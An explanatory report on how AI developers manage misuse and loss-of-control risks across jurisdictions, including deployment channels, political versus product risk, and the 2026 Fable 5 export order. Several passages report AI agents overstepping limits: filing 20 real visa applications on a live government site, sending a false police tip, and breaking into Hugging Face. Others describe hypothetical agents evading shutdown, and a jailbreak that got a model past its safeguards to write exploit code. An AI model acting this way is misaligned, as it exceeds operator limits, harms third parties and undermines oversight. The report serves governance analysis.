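# How AI developers manage misuse and loss-of-control risks across jurisdictions

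## What developers have to control, and where

An AI developer is a company that trains an AI model and decides on its release, whether or not it also sells access. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the company adjusts during training until the model can write text and computer code and answer questions on many subjects. Almost a billion people use such general-purpose systems in their daily lives, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts with evidence up to December 2025. The larger developers offer the same model in many countries at once. They have to stop people from doing harm with it and stop the model from acting outside its instructions, under authorities whose rules and deadlines differ. They also face political risk, which is the risk that government decisions disrupt their business,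 even when the model works as intended.

An AI agent is a model that acts through software tools to pursue a goal, such as by opening websites, running code, sending messages or making payments. Its mistakes are harder to catch than a chatbot's, because a person decides what to do with a chatbot's answers, while an agent's action may be over before anybody reads about it. On 16 October 2026, the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, voluntary guidance on agents that do things nobody authorised. The guidance, which uses the term "super intelligence" for advanced AI, describes an agent as typically consisting of at least one generative model and "scaffolding", the software that supplies its tools. A larger system may contain several sub-agents and a program that coordinates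 them.

### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse means that a person or organisation uses a model to cause harm. In an everyday case, a fraudster has a chatbot write convincing fake messages from a bank. In a severe case, a group relies on a model to get through the laboratory steps of making a biological weapon.

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a January 2025 draft guideline from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, assesses risk by combining the probability of a harm with its size, and counts only the risk that the model adds to what existed before. Testing what a model knows is not enough to determine that added risk, because a weapon also requires materials, equipment and a means of delivery. A model may help with only one or two of the steps involved, so controls on materials may reduce the risk more than anything the developer does. Developers have had to act without knowing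 how much risk their models add. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several of them added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons.

Loss of control means that a model acts outside its instructions or limits and human oversight fails to constrain it. In an everyday case, a coding agent with permission to repair one file deletes a folder its user had told it to leave alone. In a severe case, an agent copies its own weights to outside servers and keeps running after the company tries to shut it down. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, uses a similar definition that also centres on the failure of human oversight.

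Many specialists would not count the deleted folder as a loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for systems that operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control", and judges that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for that. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) quotes another wording from the same report, under which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible", and adopts it to keep emergency planning for catastrophes separate from everything else. The definition in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) reproduces, is looser. It concerns humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and the loss need not be permanent. The reading in *Signals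 in the Noise* (2026) is looser still, and technically counts a chatbot getting round one of its own guardrails as a loss-of-control event.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), written for Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reviews these and other definitions and finds no consensus. It instead proposes degrees of loss of control, based on severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), and places 12 scenarios from the literature on these two axes. "Deviation" covers events that cause some harm but stay below the economic threshold that US agencies use for national-level events. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. The paper acknowledges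 that none of these boundaries is exact.

A broad definition of loss of control is more useful to a company that has to run a service. The cases it will encounter are small ones, and an agent that oversteps a minor limit has found a gap that a more capable agent could use for something worse. The drawback, which Stix and colleagues raise, is that repeated alarms over minor cases could lead people to ignore serious ones. The definition also has legal consequences. California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers must identify and report, and the EU code treats it as a systemic risk that they must assess and mitigate. Without a shared definition, the same event could trigger a legal duty in one jurisdiction but not in another.

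### When the AI system is the source

The US guidance of October 2026 avoids much of this dispute by defining a smaller unit, the control incident. NIST, NSA and CISA define it as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the explicit or implicit limits their operator set, whether those limits define the task or protect human oversight. An event counts even if it harms nobody outside the company.

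The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source of the problem, from the older concept of a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its data is the target. An agent that breaks into another firm's server without instructions causes both. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment may cause only a control incident, and a thief who copies a customer database by hand causes only a cybersecurity incident.

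A case from Anthropic's testing shows loss of control without misuse. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, recounts that the company asked a model to fill out a practice copy of a US government form, but the copy failed to load. The model found the real form on a live State Department website and used it to submit 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. No one had hacked the model or told it to use the real site. The department processed none of the applications and said that nobody had compromised its systems.

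An action is "uninstructed" here if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. Actions caused by prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in a web page or document that the model reads, are therefore instructed, as are those caused by a backdoor that somebody deliberately built into a model. NIST, NSA and CISA do not treat such actions as the primary cause of a control incident. Hoefer makes the same distinction for a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, because a person was trying to make the system misbehave, even though the headlines may look similar.

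TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga, calls this exclusion a blind spot. The complaint is fair from the victim's side, since an agent with valid credentials does the same damage no matter who steered it. But the developer still needs the distinction because it identifies which defence failed. The developer has to keep hostile text from steering the model to defend against prompt injection, and limit what the model can reach to defend against uninstructed action.

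Some events are hard to classify. According to the same article, Anthropic's test machines had a live internet connection because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner, while the models' instructions described an offline simulation. An agent that then accessed a real company's systems probably acted without instructions if the operator's implicit limits excluded real companies, but a lawyer could credibly argue the opposite. Such arguments may well arise even though the guidance is voluntary. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a law firm's commentary, predicts that the guidance's definitions will shape contracts, insurance questionnaires and the disclosure of documents in lawsuits.

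A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. If a network filter had stopped Anthropic's model from reaching the State Department's site, the attempt would have been a near miss.

### What each deployment channel leaves in the developer's hands

A deployment channel is the route by which a model reaches its users. The four main channels are the developer's own app; its programming interface (API), through which another company's software sends requests to the model; a cloud reseller, which sells access on its own platform; and downloadable weights, which anyone can copy and run. The developer's control decreases roughly in that order, though details vary with the contract.

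| Channel | What the developer can see | What it can change | What it can switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own app | Accounts and conversations, within its privacy terms | The model, its standing instructions and its filters | One account, one feature, one country or the whole service |
| API | Requests and answers, usually without the identity of the customer's own users | The model and its filters, but not the customer's software | A customer's access, or the model for everyone |
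| Cloud reseller | Whatever the contract provides for | The versions it supplies, often only with the reseller's help | Its supply to the reseller; single customers often only through the reseller |
| Downloadable weights | Public reports and what hosting sites pass on | Future versions only | No copy that somebody has already downloaded |

Agents complicate the middle rows. When a business runs an agent on a model it reaches over the internet, the vendor has the record of the agent's steps, as TechRadar's contributor points out, while the business has the logs of the systems the agent acted on, so neither can reconstruct the whole event alone. Safeguards can also weaken if the developer lets customers fine-tune a model through an API, which means training it further on their own data. The U.S. AI Safety Institute warns that this can make a model refuse dangerous requests less often.

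When a developer sells through a reseller, it depends on that company to know the customer and pass on reports of problems. In May 2026 NIST held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that the workshop identified a need for stronger contract terms on who must notify whom and which vendor is responsible for what. Many existing contracts seem to leave these questions open.

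A developer cannot take back a model's weights after releasing them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users can then remove the safeguards more easily and run the model where nobody monitors it, and Somani and colleagues add that unmonitored modification also makes loss of control harder to detect. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the resulting risks as spreading "internationally and irreversibly". After release, the developer can still ask hosting platforms to act against versions altered for misuse, and it can publish a better version, though nobody has to install it. It must take nearly all other measures before release, such as keeping dangerous material out of the training data. For this reason, the U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests that developers consider offering a model through an API first, where they can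 still roll it back or withdraw it, and releasing the weights only once they understand its effects.

### Harm before release

Developers ought to have the most control inside the company, where they own or rent the machines, keep the logs and decide who may use the model. Yet in 2026 models being tested repeatedly affected people who had no part in the tests. Between July and October, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of agents taking unauthorised actions during training or evaluation, according to a TechRadar article. The article's contributor puts the true number above 80 and says about half of the incidents reached an outside party. The higher figure deserves some caution because it is his own tally and he works for a company that sells security services.

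In one case, an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July. The company did not notice for 72 days, although it had every technical means of seeing the message. Being able to observe a model is of little use unless a person or program checks the right log.

Employees can also misuse a model that the public has never seen. For models with sufficiently severe risks, the U.S. AI Safety Institute proposes that developers log what staff do with them, allow only some employees to use them, or require several people to use them together. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that developers now use AI systems to automate major parts of their own safety work and oversight. Its research aims include ways for outside authorities to learn of internal deployments that cross regulatory thresholds. A rule that applies only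 once a product goes on sale would not cover these internal uses.

### One request, four countries

Jurisdiction is a state's authority to apply its law to a person, company or event. A single use of a model can fall under several jurisdictions because different laws apply based on different facts about that use.

An Indian citizen works in Munich as an engineer for the German subsidiary of an Indian manufacturing group. The group buys access to an American developer's model through a cloud reseller, which stores the logs in Singapore. The engineer asks an agent to rehearse an order on a practice copy of a supplier's website. The copy does not load, so the agent finds the supplier's live site, hosted in Singapore, and places 40 real orders.

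Because she is in Germany, German and EU law are relevant. The EU's AI Act applies to companies that put AI models on the EU market, wherever they are based, and its General Data Protection Regulation can apply to foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU.

If she is Indian, her nationality changes little. But US export rules can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country, so if the agent handled controlled technical data, the answer could be different for a colleague of another nationality in the same office. Ownership can also change the answer, because US sanctions rules treat a company as blocked when blocked persons own 50 per cent or more of it. A sale of shares in Mumbai could therefore determine whether an office in Munich may remain a customer.

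Storing the logs in Singapore puts them within reach of its courts, but US authorities can still demand them. The developer is based in the United States, and the CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US authorities require a provider under US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, even if the data is abroad. If only the reseller controls the logs, the demand has to go to the reseller.

Singapore is also the place of harm, so it would still have an interest in the case if the logs were moved elsewhere. Its Computer Misuse Act can apply to people outside the country when the affected computer is inside it, although it is far from clear whose intent a prosecutor would cite when the agent acted on its own. Harm abroad has already happened. TechRadar lists the Medicare portal of Services Australia, a government agency, among the outside systems that lab tests affected in 2026, and it reports that OpenAI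 took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach.

If the engineer had told the agent to break into the supplier's site, the event would have been misuse and a cybersecurity incident, and the same four countries would have had an interest in it. In either case, the developer might not know that these countries had an interest, because the reseller may hold information about the engineer's location, her passport and the owners of her employer that the developer never asked for. If the group had downloaded the weights and run the model itself, the developer would probably have heard of the 40 orders only if the supplier complained.

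## Telling product risk from political risk

Product risk comes from what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how its safeguards fail, whereas political risk comes from governments and political events. The 40 mistaken orders in the Munich example began with something the agent did, so the developer can make a repeat less likely by changing the model or the tools it can access. If the German government had instead forbidden its companies to use American models, no change to the model would have restored the service. In June 2026, one kind of risk turned into the other for Anthropic in about a day.

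### Political risk in the business literature

Scholars developed the idea of political risk for companies with mines, oil fields and factories abroad. Sottilotta (2013), in *Political Risk*, traces it to the 1960s, when investors feared that newly independent states would confiscate their property. She sorts the many definitions proposed since then into five families. Under Stefan Robock's influential 1971 definition, political risk exists when political change causes breaks in the business environment that are hard to anticipate and could significantly affect a particular enterprise's profit or other goals.

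This last condition separates political risk from political instability. Fitzpatrick's *The Definition and Assessment of Political Risk in International Business* (1983) gives the example of Italy, which had changed governments more than 40 times in 36 years without much danger to foreign companies. Sottilotta warns that a country can also look calm when the risk is already high, because risk is the likelihood of an event, which may not have happened yet.

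Robock also distinguished macro risk from micro risk. Macro risk comes from political changes aimed at all foreign companies, such as a law that makes them store their customers' data inside the country. Micro risk affects only selected industries or companies with specific characteristics, and an order against two models from one developer is an extreme example. According to Sottilotta, most authors mean macro risk when they write about political risk in general, while assessing micro risk requires a study of the industry or even the firm. A good country rating is therefore poor evidence that a government will not act against a particular AI company.

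Kobrin (1979), in *Political Risk*, reviewed the early research and tried to define the concept more precisely. His subject was broad, and Hartwell and Devinney (2021), in *Populism political risk and pandemics*, quote a list of his that ranges from violence and instability to expropriation, discriminatory taxes and competition from state-owned firms. Fitzpatrick reports several of his objections to the field. Researchers had not clearly separated the political events that matter to a company from those that don't, and they concentrated on sudden breaks at the expense of slow change. They also tended to assume that government intervention is harmful. But an order that stops a dangerous model may cost its developer a lot of money and still be good for everybody else. Calling something a political risk therefore identifies whose business it threatens without settling whether the government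 is right.

A later account comes closer to the distinction that a developer needs. Gould-Davies (2019), in *The Softness and Hardness of Political Risk*, separates intrinsic risks, without which nobody could produce or sell anything, from extrinsic ones, which come from nature, crime and politics. One can imagine a world in which politics never interferes with markets, but not one in which production never goes wrong. AI fits this scheme with one awkward exception. Gould-Davies puts crime on the extrinsic side because he has in mind thieves who take a company's goods. A criminal who misuses a model harms other people by means of the product, and the developer's own safeguards affect how easily he can do it, so misuse belongs with product risk. (Gould-Davies also counts pressure from civil society as political risk, which is wider than the usage here.)

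Two older assumptions about political risk fit AI badly. Companies expected more political trouble farther from home, and a 1970s scheme that Sottilotta describes put the United States among the least risky political systems. But the order that took Anthropic's best models offline came from the company's own government. Companies also expected less trouble if their assets were easy to move. Yet one letter was enough to shut down a hosted model, although no government could close a company's mines in every country that way.

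### Five questions for sorting a risk

Suppose a chatbot stops answering questions about an election in one country. The cause could be a faulty filter, which an engineer can identify from the logs and fix the same day, or a demand from the country's election commission, which leaves the engineer nothing to repair. Users see the same thing either way. Five questions help to tell such cases apart.

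| Question | Product risk | Political risk |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the harm? | Something the model does, or something a user gets it to do | A government's decision or a political event |
| Who can lower its probability? | Mostly the developer, through training, safeguards and limits on access | Mostly officials, legislators and judges, whom the developer can try to persuade |
| What evidence bears on it? | Tests, logs, and reports from users and outside researchers | Laws, official letters, court filings and what officials say in negotiations |
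| Which remedy works? | A corrected model, a better filter, a withdrawn feature | Negotiation, a licence, a lawsuit, or leaving the market |
| Who sets the deadline? | Whoever could exploit the flaw, and the developer's own safety rules | The authority that issues the order |

Whether a risk is labelled product or political depends on what starts the harm. The answers to the other questions help decide who should work on it. A law may set the deadline for reporting a purely technical failure, but that doesn't make the failure political. When several answers disagree, the company is usually dealing with two problems that occurred together, and it should write down separately what would end each one.

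### Fable 5: a bypass becomes an export order

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer, went to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had notified the government of the Fable release several times beforehand and that nobody objected.

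Two days later, on Thursday evening, Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and resells its models, called administration officials. Amazon's researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

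Officials spent hours on Friday, 12 June, trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to an Anthropic source, the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without giving further details. Anthropic did not take them down. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account that it received an export control directive at 5:21 p.m. suspending access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

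As in the Munich example, nationality mattered because the order rested on US export rules. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes the directive as the first known use of those powers against a particular frontier model. A developer that knew each user's nationality could have kept serving Americans. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and the order took effect immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. Willison, whose script queried Fable 5 about once a minute, lost access at 9:59 p.m., four hours and 38 minutes after the directive arrived.

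The government's public reason was that hostile actors could bypass the safeguards on a model unusually capable of cyberattacks. Officials told Axios that they did not regard other companies' models as national security threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. They also complained about Anthropic's conduct. A source familiar with the government's thinking spoke of a "lack of seriousness". Bracy reports in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* that a senior official told Politico the controls were a last resort after hours of begging the company to cooperate.

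Anthropic replied that the bypass gave an attacker nothing new. In its own tests, several less capable models, among them GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstrated exploit. These results are good evidence about the technique in Amazon's report but weaker evidence about the government's larger worry, because a different technique might reach abilities that only Mythos has. Anthropic said that nobody had yet found such a general bypass, but that making any model fully resistant to bypasses is probably impossible.

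Most outside experts who commented agreed with Anthropic on the technical question. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report and concluded that it did not describe a jailbreak. In Ma's *‘It’s not a jailbreak’* (2026), she calls the technique a way of asking for help that defenders need. Anthropic showed her the report, though that hardly makes her wrong. Nearly 80 security executives and experts, by Bracy's count, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, and the number later passed 170, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). They argued that other models find software flaws every day, that Chinese models with downloadable weights were only months behind, and that the order took the best tools away from defenders.

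DW also reported criticism of Anthropic. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, accused the company of claiming the functions of a government for itself. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, called the order "hasty and uninformed" but also didn't want safety to depend on the goodwill of a single firm.

#### Two remedies at once

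The technical remedy was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks suspicious requests. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique from Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. The company's figure covers only that technique, not how well the model resists others. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers them instead.

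The political remedy was negotiation. Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington the first weekend and worked with officials for about two weeks. On 26 June the government let it restore access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on Fable 5, and users could return on 1 July. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the result as "alignment" with US interests. Anthropic promised the government closer cooperation, including earlier access to new models.

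Outsiders can't tell which remedy ended the order, because the two arrived together. Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI, the US government's testing centre, examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This suggests that the classifier was not the only reason the order ended. If the old safeguards were already good, officials must have wanted something else as well, perhaps confidence that the company would act when they called.

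The answers to the five questions agree. A flaw in the safeguards started the affair, and before the release Anthropic was the party best placed to prevent it. By Friday evening the government had set the deadline, only it could restore access, and a better test result alone would not have reopened the service. The source familiar with the government's thinking claimed that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access instead of dismissing the report as isolated. This is one party's account, but if it is even partly right, the company's behaviour in the first day mattered more than the severity of the bypass.

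#### Effects outside the United States

The order exposed people who had no part in the dispute to political risk. Al Carns, a British member of parliament and former armed forces minister, complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British companies were testing and British hospitals were piloting. The United Kingdom asked for an exemption, but the US government refused. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, said France would not buy models that someone could switch off overnight, and Bruno Retailleau, a candidate to succeed him, called the episode a wake-up call.

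Europe has limited means to act on such warnings soon. Clemens Fuest, who heads the German economic institute ifo, put Europe's share of the world's AI infrastructure below 5%, against 75% for the United States. But earlier in June, before the order, the European Commission had proposed a package to strengthen Europe's own chips, cloud services and AI, and the order gave the package's supporters a new argument. Anthropic therefore faces a second, slower political risk, which is that it could lose European customers because of something its own government did.

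Political risk can also raise product risk. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned in Ma's article that developers might now keep more models in-house and talk less to the government about possible vulnerabilities. Unreported flaws tend to last longer. An administration official told Axios that anything at Mythos level or above would have to go through the administration, which another person called a "de-facto licensing regime". A micro risk that began with one company could then become a condition of doing business for every leading developer.

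### Harder cases

#### The Pentagon and the "supply chain risk"

Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, is harder to classify as product or political risk because the department objected to a safeguard that worked. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises the company's version, in which the department began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government, then insisted in September on having it for "all lawful uses". In this account, Anthropic gave up every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

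According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth took three steps against Anthropic on 27 February and 3 March 2026. They designated the company a supply chain risk to national security, told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. No American company had received the label before, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

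Anthropic (2026) explains in its brief to the appeals court that it needed two lawsuits because the government had used two statutes. One designation rests on 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and the other on 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the § 3252 designation in March and struck it down in August. She called the government's record "slim" and found that the department had violated Anthropic's right to free speech. But on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the § 4713 designation by two votes to one.

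ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority of the appeals judges held that the law turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges did not accuse the company of bad intentions. But because Anthropic admits building restrictions into Claude, the majority found that the Pentagon could reasonably fear it would add more and stop the model from doing work the contract allowed. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson disagreed. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her view that the statute does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

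On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the ruling. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely, because the same court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The § 4713 designation was then still in force, so the Defense Department could remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. The ruling did not prevent other federal agencies from using it.

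Under the test, this case is mostly political risk. A government decision started it, the evidence consists of contracts and statutes, and no classifier would help. The question of who could lower the probability fits less neatly, because Anthropic could have done so itself by dropping its last two limits. It regards those limits as safeguards against misuse, so dropping them would have meant accepting a product risk to reduce a political one.

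America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, which supports the government, argues that a company may decline military business but cannot become embedded in military systems and then keep a private veto over lawful operations. Anthropic's side answered in court that a department that dislikes a product can choose not to buy it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). That seems a strong argument against the supply-risk label, which also affects contractors, but it is less effective against the concern about dependence because the department was already using Claude when the dispute began.

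The financial damage is hard to judge. Anthropic claims to have lost billions of dollars in business, but no court has confirmed that figure. It nevertheless joined the Nasdaq on 19 November after raising $81.3 billion from investors, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul.

#### DeepSeek

DeepSeek is a Chinese developer that sells access to its models through an app and an API and publishes weights that anyone can download. Several governments have restricted it, for reasons that are easy to confuse from headlines alone. South Korea's privacy regulator had new downloads of the app suspended in February 2025 over its handling of personal data, and downloads resumed in April after the company revised its practices. Italy's data protection authority had acted against the app on similar grounds in January. Australia banned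 DeepSeek from government devices in February, citing national security.

The South Korean case was largely a product problem. The regulator set a deadline, and DeepSeek could resolve the case by changing what it did with data. The Australian ban is closer to political risk because part of the concern is that Chinese authorities could demand the data, which DeepSeek can't fix with an update. An Australian firm that runs the downloaded weights on its own machines need not send anything to China, but officials may still object to the supplier.

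The United States has since restricted DeepSeek under the kind of powers it used against Anthropic. In *DeepSeek Order Raises Stakes For AI Supply Chain Diligence*, published on 4 December, Howard and Lerman (2026) treat the new federal restrictions as a sign that supply chain authorities are becoming a more important tool. Lawmakers seem to have written such powers with foreign suppliers in mind, so DeepSeek, a Chinese company, is a less surprising target than Anthropic, which is based in San Francisco. Anthropic faces restrictions because it limits what its customer may do, while DeepSeek faces the same general type of restrictions amid rivalry between states. The two companies would therefore need quite different arguments to get the restrictions lifted.

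#### When the government is the misuser

A police ministry might buy access to a model through a local reseller and use it to search private messages for people who plan to attend a protest. This is misuse and therefore product risk. If an ordinary customer did this, the developer would close the account and perhaps inform the police. But here the police are the customer, and the ministry may be able to classify the logs, point to a law that permits the search, or threaten to block the developer's other products in the country.

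The developer then faces a product risk and a political risk from the same organisation. Closing the account may stop the misuse but also provoke the retaliation. The state that wants the searches can also legalise them, so legality doesn't settle the matter, and a phrase such as "all lawful uses" offers less protection than it seems to, especially to a company that sells to many governments.

The two sides disagree about whether the Pentagon's intended uses would have been misuse. In any case, a developer may have trouble finding out how a military customer uses its model. Adevărul relays an Al Jazeera report that American forces used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. When a customer works on classified systems, the developer probably depends on the customer's word for much of what it knows, and it has to rely on contract terms where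 it could otherwise use monitoring.

### Can anyone really separate the two?

These cases invite the objection that the distinction is artificial. Washington would have had no reason to restrict Fable 5 without the bypass, but the bypass would have mattered less to a government that trusted the company. In the Pentagon dispute, a safeguard was itself the alleged risk. The problem extends beyond these cases because somebody has to decide which uses of a model count as harmful, and on surveillance or weapons that is a political decision. Gould-Davies can define political risk as extrinsic because he can imagine making and selling things without political interference, but it is much harder to imagine deciding what an AI model should refuse to do without politics.

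The objection is right about causes, and a company can't expect every risk to be clearly one kind or the other. But the same people can't necessarily deal with both, because the engineers who reproduce a bypass can't get an export order lifted, and a lawyer's successful appeal doesn't make the model safer. Companies have also tended to neglect political risk. Fitzpatrick found that they usually assessed it only after a major event forced them to, and Gould-Davies describes colleagues who regard political work as a soft function that anyone can do.

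Mistaking product risk for political risk, or the reverse, leads a developer to respond to the wrong problem. A developer that assumes officials citing "national security" are merely hostile may leave a real flaw unfixed, which is roughly what the administration accused Anthropic of doing. Conversely, treating every official demand as a technical fault means the developer will keep adding filters when the official wanted it to return a phone call or give up a principle.

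In a case like Fable 5, the head of security should be responsible for reproducing the bypass, checking whether weaker models can do the same, and closing it. Someone with legal and diplomatic experience should handle the order, which means getting the government's demand in writing, finding out what would satisfy it, and preparing a challenge in case nothing does. They need a superior who can weigh the two problems against each other, because neither can decide alone whether to accept a measure such as a classifier that blocks harmless debugging requests. That classifier may be poor engineering but still worth accepting to get the service back.

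## Setting one standard of safeguards for many legal systems

A classifier that blocks questions about nerve agents works the same way in Lyon as in Los Angeles, but the authorities in each place want different documents as proof that it works. A developer can therefore build most of its protection against product risk once, then document it for each authority. It usually does this in a safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities it considers dangerous and which safeguards each level of danger requires. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a framework meant to satisfy both California and the European Union.

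### From a list of models to a release decision

To set one standard, a developer first lists its models and the legal entities responsible for them. Which models the laws cover depends largely on the amount of computation used to train them. The EU's threshold for "systemic risk", roughly the risk of very large-scale harm, is 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. California's SB 53 starts at 10^26. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would therefore be subject to the EU's duties but not California's. The list should also include models that only employees use, because SB 53 also covers the risks of internal use.

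OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with California's law and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for complying with the EU code. The Irish company's directors oversee systemic risk for EU purposes.

Lawyers then write each country's legal duties as tasks with deadlines, such as running a test or publishing a document. They match each duty to the safeguard or test that the developer already has, and list the evidence for it. One piece of work often covers several duties. For example, OpenAI treats the EU's model report and California's transparency report as the same document.

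A gap exists where a developer's policy doesn't cover a legal duty. OpenAI's older policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The EU code also requires developers to assess manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI covers both in its newer document, but it describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory and its work on manipulation as being at an early stage. It expects to deal with manipulation mainly by monitoring after release. The newer document formally fills the gap, but it probably doesn't give the company a test that could stop a release.

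Finally, the developer names who may approve or refuse a release. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. If they justify going ahead largely by the risks that competitors create anyway, the board and a separate trust must also approve the risk report. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and a board committee oversees the process. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that, since OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, a model has needed one safety review to move from research to employee use and another to reach the public.

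Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) leaves approval to "the appropriate governance function" without saying who that is, which an employee with doubts about a release needs to know. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, from the newsletter frontierrisk, calls the governance section thin.

The procedure should also specify what happens when a local board refuses a release that headquarters wants. If the Irish directors object because a test showed the model to be dangerous, their reason applies in every country, so the release should stop in all of them. If they object because a document required in Europe is missing, the model can still go on sale in Japan.

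### The EU Code's risk cycle

The AI Act's duties for the most advanced models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Act is vague about how to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks. The European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice with more detail in July 2025. Developers who sign it have a lighter administrative burden, because regulators will take adherence as evidence of compliance. According to CSET, OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic supported the code, while Meta refused to sign. Meta must still comply with the Act.

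Suppose a developer is about to release a model that is better at chemistry than its predecessor. The developer first identifies the model's risks. The code requires every signatory to examine four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The developer must also look for other risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. For each risk, it writes a scenario, such as a chemistry student using the model to make a nerve agent.

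The developer then analyses the scenario by searching the literature and past incidents and testing the model. It may also compare what novices achieve with and without the model's help. It uses this evidence to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and compares the estimate with risk tiers it defined in advance. If the risk is too high, the developer adds safeguards and repeats the analysis. The code's examples of safeguards include filtering the training data, changing the model's behaviour and opening access in stages, according to the law firm BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The developer should release the model only when every risk is acceptable, and has to keep monitoring it afterwards.

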